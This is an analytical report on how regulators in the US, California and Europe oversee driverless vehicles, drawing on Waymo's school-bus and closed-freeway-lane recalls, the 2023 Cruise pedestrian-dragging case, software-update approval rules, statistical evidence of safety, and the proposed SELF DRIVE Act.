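On 12 January 2026 another Waymo vehicle in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The vehicle first stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

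The immediate cause here was a person's wrong answer, although the fault looks the same from the roadside. The November update stopped the software from putting the flow of traffic ahead of waiting for the bus, but it could not prevent this kind of error. An investigator who examined only the driving software would have missed the person's mistake.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a further inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Austin had counted its 19 before the December recall. If most incidents came after the update, the total must be higher than 25.

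Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That suggests its later changes helped, though schools were closed for part of that period and not every violation leads to a citation.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with roadworks show more clearly how a fault can persist after its official remedy. In April and May 2026, Waymo vehicles drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

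Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the vehicles on 29 June. Its vehicles were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury.

California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, two days after the last of these incidents. It barred the company's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too, although the order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

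On 20 November Waymo announced two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the police-signal problem before it filed the report, but at the end of November it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem. For now, the remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

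Waymo used a similar temporary remedy for flooded roads. On faster roads, its vehicles could slow down but fail to stop before deep water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. A fleet operator can impose such limits within hours, which is a safety advantage over privately owned cars. But a "completed" interim remedy may leave the software's original weakness in place.

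### Cruise in October 2023

Waymo's cases involved disputes about whether its repairs worked, while the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, was about whether regulators had the facts. In 2023, Cruise was running driverless cars in San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

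Pulling out of traffic is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the car did not detect that a person was underneath it, so the maneuver injured that person further.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next morning, but did not mention it. California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that connection problems had probably affected the showing. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials, but it criticised them for relying on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

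The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

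NHTSA took longer, and it was September 2024 when Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision for at least two years. That November, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. These were small sums for a company that had received billions of dollars from General Motors. Losing its California permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

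The crash would have appeared in NHTSA's data even if nobody had discovered the omission. But a timely report that a robotaxi had struck a pedestrian after another car hit her would have given NHTSA little reason to examine the pull-over manoeuvre, where the fault lay.

### Withdrawal of approval in Europe

In Europe, market surveillance authorities can order recalls. An approval authority can also withdraw a type approval, for example if the manufacturer fails to correct production that no longer matches the approved type. UN Regulation 185 will add its own in-service reporting once it is in force.

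Withdrawing an approval stops the manufacturer from selling more vehicles under it, but does not by itself repair those already on the road, so authorities may prefer a recall. After the diesel emissions scandal, Germany's KBA ordered Volkswagen to repair about 2.4 million cars in the country. The KBA could still withdraw the approval if the company did not comply.

The fastest way to deal with a fault in a robotaxi service may be through its local operating permission, as in California. A German authority can restrict an operating area without waiting for other member states to agree that the vehicle type is unsafe.

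### When does a software update need approval?

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. A manufacturer must have a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The system must record which software each vehicle has, check that updates are compatible and protect them from tampering. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

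Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the approval authority decides what is needed. Three invented updates to a motorway system give an idea of the range:

| Update | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New colours on the navigation screen | The manufacturer records its assessment and releases the update |
| A retrained driving model for the same roads and speeds | The authority revises the approval file, or extends the approval if it needs new tests |
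| A new function, or a much higher top speed | An extension with new tests, or a new approval if the change is too large |

An identification number called an RXSWIN links a vehicle's software to the relevant approval. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle to check whether its software is approved.

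However, the manufacturer makes the first assessment, which is difficult for a driving model. An engineer who changes a braking limit can identify the functions that use it, but retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in situations with no obvious connection to the new data. An authority could ask for the same scenarios to be run after every retraining, but Regulation 156 does not specify any.

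### How the August 2025 release would have reached European roads

Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to release the software that caused the school-bus fault. It decided for itself what to test and how fast to update the fleet. It released the fix the same way, seven to nine weeks after most vehicles had received the faulty version.

Under European approval, Waymo would have had to assess the new prediction method and, if it affected the approved system, take the change to the authority. Someone outside the company could then have asked about school buses, but might well not have, because the change concerned prediction in general. Repeating a test in which the vehicle must wait for a school bus would have been more likely to expose the fault than another document review.

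The European route could also have delayed the repair, since a correction to a driving model may need the same assessment as the change that caused the problem. While waiting, Waymo could have kept its vehicles away from schools at the relevant times, which is roughly what Austin asked it to do and it declined.

### Is correction after sale enough for software?

The case for relying on updates is strong where a company owns its fleet. Waymo repaired more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days. In an ordinary recall, owners must take their cars to a workshop, and many never do. The company can also use one vehicle's mistake to improve all the others, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss does not make other drivers better.

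The same connection can spread a fault just as widely. Worn brake parts usually fail at different times in different cars, but a faulty software release puts the same error in every vehicle that receives it. Waymo's fleet, driving two million miles a week, covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November while some or all of its vehicles had the school-bus fault.

Companies can reduce this risk by installing a new version on a few vehicles first. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. The 12 citations Waymo knew of work out to about one per 1.5 million miles. A trial with 5 percent of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a week, so it would average about one citation every 15 weeks. Good internal monitoring would find the problem sooner, but Cruise estimated that its dragging fault might cause a similar serious collision only once in 10 million to 100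 million miles.

Outsiders noticed the school-bus fault partly because buses have cameras and a school district counted the violations. A robotaxi that fails to give way on a quiet side street leaves no such record outside the company. Regulators could require companies to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes, but they would still depend on each company to recognise its violations and describe them honestly.

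A fast repair is also of limited use if it is incomplete. NHTSA opened its recall query on the school buses almost a year after Waymo finished the update. California acted much faster on the freeways because it could restrict a permit, but it issued its order only after several months of incidents.

Stopped school buses and closed lanes are predictable situations, so vehicles can be tested on them before a violation occurs. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency was developing tests of driving behaviour in response to such incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until they are finished, companies will keep choosing which situations to test before each release.

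## How safe must a driverless vehicle be, and what evidence could show it before sale?

Before anyone can choose tests for a driverless vehicle, someone has to decide what result would be good enough. Laws and proposals use four thresholds:

1. The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Level 4 regulation both take this approach, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), which finds a minor weakness in how they define acceptable risk.
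2. The vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 185 and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 both use this benchmark.
3. The vehicle is safer than the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.
4. Road casualties fall overall once the vehicles are in use. The UK Act has this aim as well as the second.

A vehicle can meet one safety benchmark and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city average 4 injury crashes per million miles, while sober and attentive drivers average 2. A robotaxi fleet that drives 10 million miles a year and has 30 injury crashes, or 3 per million miles, would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober and attentive one.

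Whether casualties fall depends on what the robotaxi trips replace. If all 10 million miles replace average human driving, the fleet prevents 10 injury crashes a year. But if only 6 million do, and the rest are driven empty or replace train journeys, the fleet has 30 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 24.

The fleet could also pose an unreasonable risk to one group. If wheelchair users were the victims in 8 of the 30 crashes because the system often failed to recognise them, an authority could refuse approval even if total casualties fell. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate "global" and "scenario-based" criteria, which would deal with this problem. Waymo's school-bus violations show why both are useful. The 12 citations in its recall report involved no collisions, so they did not affect its crash rate.

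RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the main argument for a low safety threshold. Systems that reach the road earlier may improve faster and save more lives in total, although a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. The argument depends on developers fixing the problems they discover, and later improvements would do little for the people their vehicles injure in the meantime.

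### Who is the "competent and careful" driver?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public about three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

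In June 2026 the UK government proposed that driverless vehicles be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would go beyond the UN rules and delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. Critics had called the benchmark unambitious for machines that do not get tired or drunk. In public workshops, people were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver, but they often found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous.

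The UN negotiators have the same difficulty. On 31 May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark and allow for national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal recognised two kinds of method.

In a reference-driver method, the manufacturer compares the system with a model of a driver in the same situation, as in Regulation 157. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. In a behaviour-based method, assessors check whether the vehicle does what good drivers do, such as anticipating hazards and signalling clearly. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch authority RDW is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark would be a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners.

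These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a robotaxi passes a parked van at 40 km/h and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. If the robotaxi reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 11 metres. A modelled driver who brakes equally hard from the same speed but takes one second to react needs about 20 metres and hits the child. The robotaxi passes the comparison, but an examiner might fail it for driving past the van too fast. Conversely, a smooth, cautious vehicle might satisfy an examiner for an hour without encountering an object that it cannot recognise.

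In July the experts kept both methods in the draft guidance, without presuming either to be better. They also added that manufacturers should select, process and interpret data about human drivers appropriately, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that used ordinary crash records without adjustment would in effect be applying the average-driver threshold, whatever it called the threshold.

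The UK's draft sets out ten principles for driving behaviour but no numerical target. The government left out a target mainly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one.

### How many miles would prove it?

The statistics support the UK's concern. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is e^(−rm). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a fleet without a death must drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

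**m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r**

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gets about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

The US road death rate has since fallen slightly, to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, the required distance rises to about 294 million miles. One death in a crash involving the fleet would raise it to about 465 million, even if another driver caused the crash.

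Driving these distances shows only that the fleet is no worse than average. If its true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would have to drive more than 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it was any safer than human drivers.

Less severe outcomes are more common, so they need far less driving. The last three rates in this table are the human benchmarks that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates:

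| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death (US, first half of 2026) | 0.0102 | 294 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A real fleet will have some injury crashes, if only because other drivers run into it, so it will need more miles than the table shows. The rate of minor injuries is also an imperfect guide to the rate of deaths. A system could avoid most low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to detect someone under the car.

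Some engineers find the calculation too simple. Strigini (2025) replies in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that the conclusion is correct if accident-free miles are the only evidence. The calculation therefore shows that judging safety before sale requires other evidence, not that it is impossible.

### What has Waymo's record established?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes a comparison with human drivers on similar roads:

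| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human rate taken as exact, so they do not cover errors in the comparison.

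The totals include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at junctions, where it had 15 against an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169. This smaller reduction is unsurprising, because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's own researchers produced the comparison. Its method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo publishes the data behind its figures and submits crash reports to NHTSA.

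The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, there were 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The estimate is based on 64 such crashes, so allowing for chance alone gives a range of roughly 59 to 75 percent. The researchers judged from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

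The results varied between cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4 percent above that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be correct because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap between them shows how much a reported reduction depends on which crashes a researcher counts.

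The most common objection concerns the roads Waymo's cars use. The company's benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for time of day. None of these cities has much snow. Waymo's record therefore provides no evidence about winter driving or about the freeway service that California stopped in November.

Under-reporting of human crashes has a limited effect on the comparison. NHTSA estimates that people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

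Critics also note that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes carries nobody, which must lower the injury figures a little. But airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82 percent.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in the category of serious injury or death, which shows a large reduction. But the three crashes in that category are too few to show how often the system will cause a very unusual crash.

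The comparison is also with all human drivers, not just careful ones. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo's injury-crash rate would be worse than theirs only if theirs were less than a fifth of the average. That seems unlikely, since careless drivers also hit careful ones, but the published data cannot rule it out. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven models.

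### Why the record does not transfer

Strigini points out that the mileage calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo regularly changes its software and combines all versions in its totals, but some evidence suggests that its results are stable. The reduction in injury crashes was already 80 percent at 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), so it has changed little through years of updates.

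That is a reason to trust Waymo's development process, but it is weaker evidence about any particular release. At two million miles a week, roughly the fleet's pace in late 2025, a new version would need seven weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than the average human driver. The August 2025 version reached most of the fleet and began passing school buses in less than seven weeks. Completely rewriting the software or changing the sensors would make the miles driven by earlier versions even less relevant.

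Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers, but not that a new company's service will be. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware has the same SAE level as Waymo's system, although it is not a commercial robotaxi.

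IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate crash rates for either company without their driverless mileage.

### What can testers learn before sale?

The Autoware result also shows that a short test programme can reject a bad system quickly. At one crash every 330 miles, a tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash within 1,000 miles. But a short programme cannot distinguish a good system from a slightly dangerous one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN texts require manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads because each can reveal different faults.

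Track tests use the vehicle's real brakes and sensors, and testers can repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. But the tests cover few situations, and they use dummy pedestrians, which do not hesitate or change their minds as people do.

Supervised driving on public roads tests the vehicle in real traffic, but the distances are usually small. Driving the 50,000 miles in California's draft rules without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. An average human driver on the roads in Waymo's benchmark would have an 83 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The safety driver also prevents some of the crashes that testers need to know about. Developers can partly make up for this by replaying each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it.

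In scenario-based assessment, engineers estimate total risk by combining the risks of many situations. In the method described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), they multiply how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add the results across the ODD.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles, the system hits the pedestrian in one of every 2,000 simulated cases, and half of those collisions cause an injury. This scenario contributes 0.025 injury crashes per million miles. If pedestrians in the next city step out ten times as often, it contributes 0.25. The estimate omits any scenario that nobody has thought of, however dangerous. Liu and colleagues found several previously unknown unsafe scenarios for Autoware, so a systematic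 search can find some of the missing scenarios, but it cannot show that none remain.

Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths, which the other methods cannot do safely. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids fatal human mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it could not reveal a mistake that only a machine would make.

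### How do assessors check a simulation?

All these results depend on whether the simulator is realistic. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a framework for judging that realism. The basic check is to run the same tests in the simulator and on a track and compare the results.

For example, a manufacturer might show that its real vehicle stops on average 3 metres before a dummy and that the simulated one stops 2.9 metres before it. An assessor should then choose a test that the manufacturer did not use to adjust the simulator, such as the same stop on a wet road. If the simulated vehicle stops in time but the real one hits the dummy, the manufacturer cannot use the simulator as evidence about wet roads, although it may still be valid for dry ones.

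Braking is the easier part of a simulation to check. The assessor also needs to know whether simulated camera and radar data cause the same recognition errors as real data, and whether simulated people behave like real ones. One test is to replay recorded drives and see whether the software makes the same decisions as it did on the road. Small differences matter most for rare events. If real pedestrians turn back halfway across the road once in 1,000 crossings and simulated ones never do, the simulation will match average behaviour almost perfectly but miss the dangerous case.

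Newer software makes some checks harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN experts in October that "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, are difficult to inspect and may not behave reproducibly. If a system has separate modules, an assessor can test whether it saw a pedestrian and then whether it chose the right response, but with a single model the assessor may be able to judge only the car's final movement.

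### Can near misses replace crashes?

Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so a much smaller fleet could record enough of them to provide statistical evidence. The European Commission's October study of human drivers compared two indicators of risk. The better one, following distance, ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88 percent of the time.

Even with that 88 percent result, nearly all of the indicator's warnings could be false alarms. For example, it might flag 80 percent of crashes and 20 percent of normal driving. If one in every 100,000 stretches of driving ends in a crash, 10 million stretches contain 100 crashes. The indicator would flag 80 of them and about two million harmless stretches, so only one warning in 25,000 would come before a crash.

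That would not matter much if the aim were to compare fleets rather than predict individual crashes, but the study does not show that a fleet with fewer short following distances will later have fewer deaths. The link between following distance and crashes is also partly circular, because a car about to hit the one in front is bound to be close to it. Following distance may be a much weaker indicator of the risk of hitting a cyclist at a junction.

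A stronger test would be to record these indicators for several automated fleets and check whether they predict the fleets' later injury rates. The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more datasets and to collect field data. If the indicators do predict injury rates, an authority could learn something useful from a few hundred thousand supervised miles, provided it also accounts for the dangers that the safety drivers prevented.

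## Could a safety case become a binding US federal standard?

The 2026 UN texts rely on a safety case because no single kind of evidence can show before sale that a driverless vehicle is safe. The United States voted for one of those texts, GTR 26, but it is unclear whether NHTSA could make safety cases compulsory at home. The legal doubt comes from a short argument:

1. A federal motor vehicle safety standard must use objective terms.
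2. Nobody can decide whether a safety case is good enough without using judgement.
3. NHTSA therefore cannot require a good safety case unless Congress changes the law.

The argument is sound against a standard that requires a convincing safety case, but much weaker against one that only requires the manufacturer to have a safety case and submit it.

### Must every federal standard be objective?

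The Vehicle Safety Act sets this condition, so NHTSA cannot waive it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice of 31 July, confirms that the condition will apply to any standard for automated driving. The notice adds that the test procedures must let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies.

This follows from self-certification. A manufacturer can measure a stopping distance before it certifies a car, but it cannot know whether an official will later find its argument persuasive. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, similarly said in a July interview that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, according to Claims Journal.

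The meaning of "objective" is less settled. The strict definition, which requires identical results and instrument readings, comes from one appeals court's 1972 airbag decision, and one of the judges disagreed with it. Another court could read the Act more loosely. But since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so NHTSA could not count on judges to accept a looser definition.

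A second legal objection is based on the Act's definition of a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. A manufacturer could argue that a rule requiring it to write certain documents regulates the company and not the vehicle.

Outside the standards, the Act gives NHTSA broad discretion. The agency can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk, and it can grant an exemption on terms it "considers appropriate". It used the exemption power to control how Zoox expands its service, but it probably could not make a standard for all robotaxis depend on the same open-ended judgement.

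### How much of a safety case depends on judgement?

Some parts of a safety case are easy to check. For a robotaxi company that claims its vehicle yields to pedestrians at night, a standard could include any of these requirements:

| Possible requirement | Would two inspectors agree? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a safety case for this software version | Yes | The argument may be poor |
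| The safety case includes a hazard analysis and pass criteria | Nearly always | The company may have chosen easy criteria |
| The vehicle stops for a dummy in dark clothes at 50 km/h | Yes, if the rule fixes the dummy, lighting and road surface | The vehicle may not recognise someone pushing a wheelchair |
| The evidence shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Often not | The result depends on the inspector |

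Only the last requirement clearly fails the 1972 definition, but it is also the one that would make the safety case a real test.

NHTSA has required documentation in a standard before. When it made electronic stability control compulsory in 2007, it had a test for whether a car spins but no suitable test for understeer, in which a car runs wide in a bend. FMVSS 126 therefore requires a manufacturer to explain on request how its system limits understeer. This gives only limited support for a compulsory safety case, because the documents cover one function and the standard does not require NHTSA to find the explanation convincing.

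### Tests, disclosure, outside review or approval

NHTSA could avoid the problem by testing behaviour directly. For example, a standard could require a vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and wait until the lights go off, which any observer could check.

Driving software may not respond the same way each time, so a car could pass the manufacturer's tests and fail NHTSA's. A system that succeeds in 99 percent of runs has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in ten runs. If the standard allowed one failure in ten, this system would almost always pass, but a system that succeeds only 80 percent of the time would also pass in about 38 percent of attempts. More runs would distinguish the two systems better but would cost more.

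A duty to hold and disclose a safety case is easier to enforce. Under such a duty, when NHTSA began investigating Waymo's school-bus violations, it could have asked for the section of the safety case on school buses and compared it with what the vehicles did. A false statement in that section could have led to a penalty. But if NHTSA asks for the safety case only after a problem occurs, nobody outside the company will have checked it before the vehicles are sold.

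An outside assessor could fill that gap. The standard could require an accredited assessor's signature on the safety case, which can be checked objectively. But the assessor's decision would depend on judgement, and a manufacturer could object that NHTSA had handed its authority to a private firm. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for independent assessment but sets no figure for how safe a vehicle must be, so two assessors could follow it and reach different conclusions.

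NHTSA has also proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). A voluntary programme does not have to meet the conditions for an FMVSS, but a company with a weak safety case can stay out of it.

Finally, NHTSA could approve each safety case before sale, though this would need legislation. Congress already requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve aircraft designs. The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the technical checking, and investigators criticised its supervision of Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Approval by NHTSA would work only if the agency had enough specialists to challenge a manufacturer's evidence.

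### What has NHTSA started?

NHTSA has chosen behaviour tests. On 10 March 2026 it announced the start of a rulemaking that it expects to produce one or more FMVSS. The federal government's agenda of planned rules lists this work as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99).

According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", or things an ADS must be able to do, and to assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also plans to choose measures that predict and track safety for each competency. The published plan does not include a safety case, although NHTSA discussed the components of one with companies and other interested groups at a workshop in November 2025.

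The rulemaking is still at the "prerule" stage and has no legal deadline. NHTSA planned to publish an advance notice in October 2026 to seek comments before drafting a rule. It is unclear whether the agency met that date. Even if it did, it would still have to propose a standard, consider comments and issue a final rule.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) was also an advance notice. It asked for comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving. Six years later there is still no standard. Morrison's aim of finishing by January 2029 is therefore ambitious, though NHTSA can now learn from far more driverless vehicles on the road.

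The notice of 31 July opened a docket, a public file for comments, on guidance for exemption applications rather than on the driving standard. NHTSA also invited suggestions for other action on automated vehicles. NACTO, which represents city transport officials, responded with broader recommendations. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) also calls for the framework to meet the needs of first responders.

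### What would the SELF DRIVE Act require?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7390, would make a safety case compulsory. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 5 February. In that version, a manufacturer could not sell an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one unless it had developed a safety case covering:

- the system's sensors, computers, brakes, steering and backup components;
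- its ODD and how it performs each part of the driving task there;
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods the manufacturer used;
- the system's safety performance and the criteria for judging it;
- how the system anticipates and responds to potential crashes;
- any lights or digital signals that warn others when the vehicle makes an emergency stop;
- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as obeying state traffic law and responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews.

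The list of competencies also includes a cybersecurity plan.

By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard requiring a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress. Manufacturers would certify that they had completed the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but nobody outside the company would have to review it before sale. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 would probably have needed its own safety case, but the company could have installed the software without showing it to anyone.

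The bill deals with the objectivity problem by leaving the main judgement to the manufacturer. The safety case must support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA could set objective requirements for the contents, so it could penalise a company for leaving out the hazard analysis, but it would have more trouble penalising one for including a poor analysis.

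NHTSA could go further and issue standards that define the competencies. The provision granting this power cites the wrong paragraph, which contains a reporting duty instead of the list of competencies. Congress would need to correct the error because a manufacturer could use it to challenge a standard. Within four years, NHTSA would also have to recommend any further standards it considered necessary.

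The bill would replace the current crash-reporting order for ADSs with a national data repository. Companies would report their mileage every quarter, which the order does not require, so outsiders could calculate crash rates if NHTSA published the figures. But the bill does not require companies to separate mileage by city or road type, and the reporting requirement would end after five years.

Other crash information would arrive more slowly. A company would have at least 30 days, instead of five, to report a death or serious injury, and would no longer have to report many minor crashes. NHTSA received reports of 517 ADS crashes under the current version of the order between June and December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up on ADS and Level 2 crashes had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. Slower reports could delay this work.

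Under the bill, vehicles that only an ADS can drive would no longer need manual controls if passengers could tell the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. This would settle the question that Tesla's Cybercab raises, at least for future vehicles. The bill would also let NHTSA authorise limited passenger and freight services during tests of vehicles that do not meet the existing standards. NHTSA could cap the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue to keep tests from becoming ordinary commercial services.

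### The truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act

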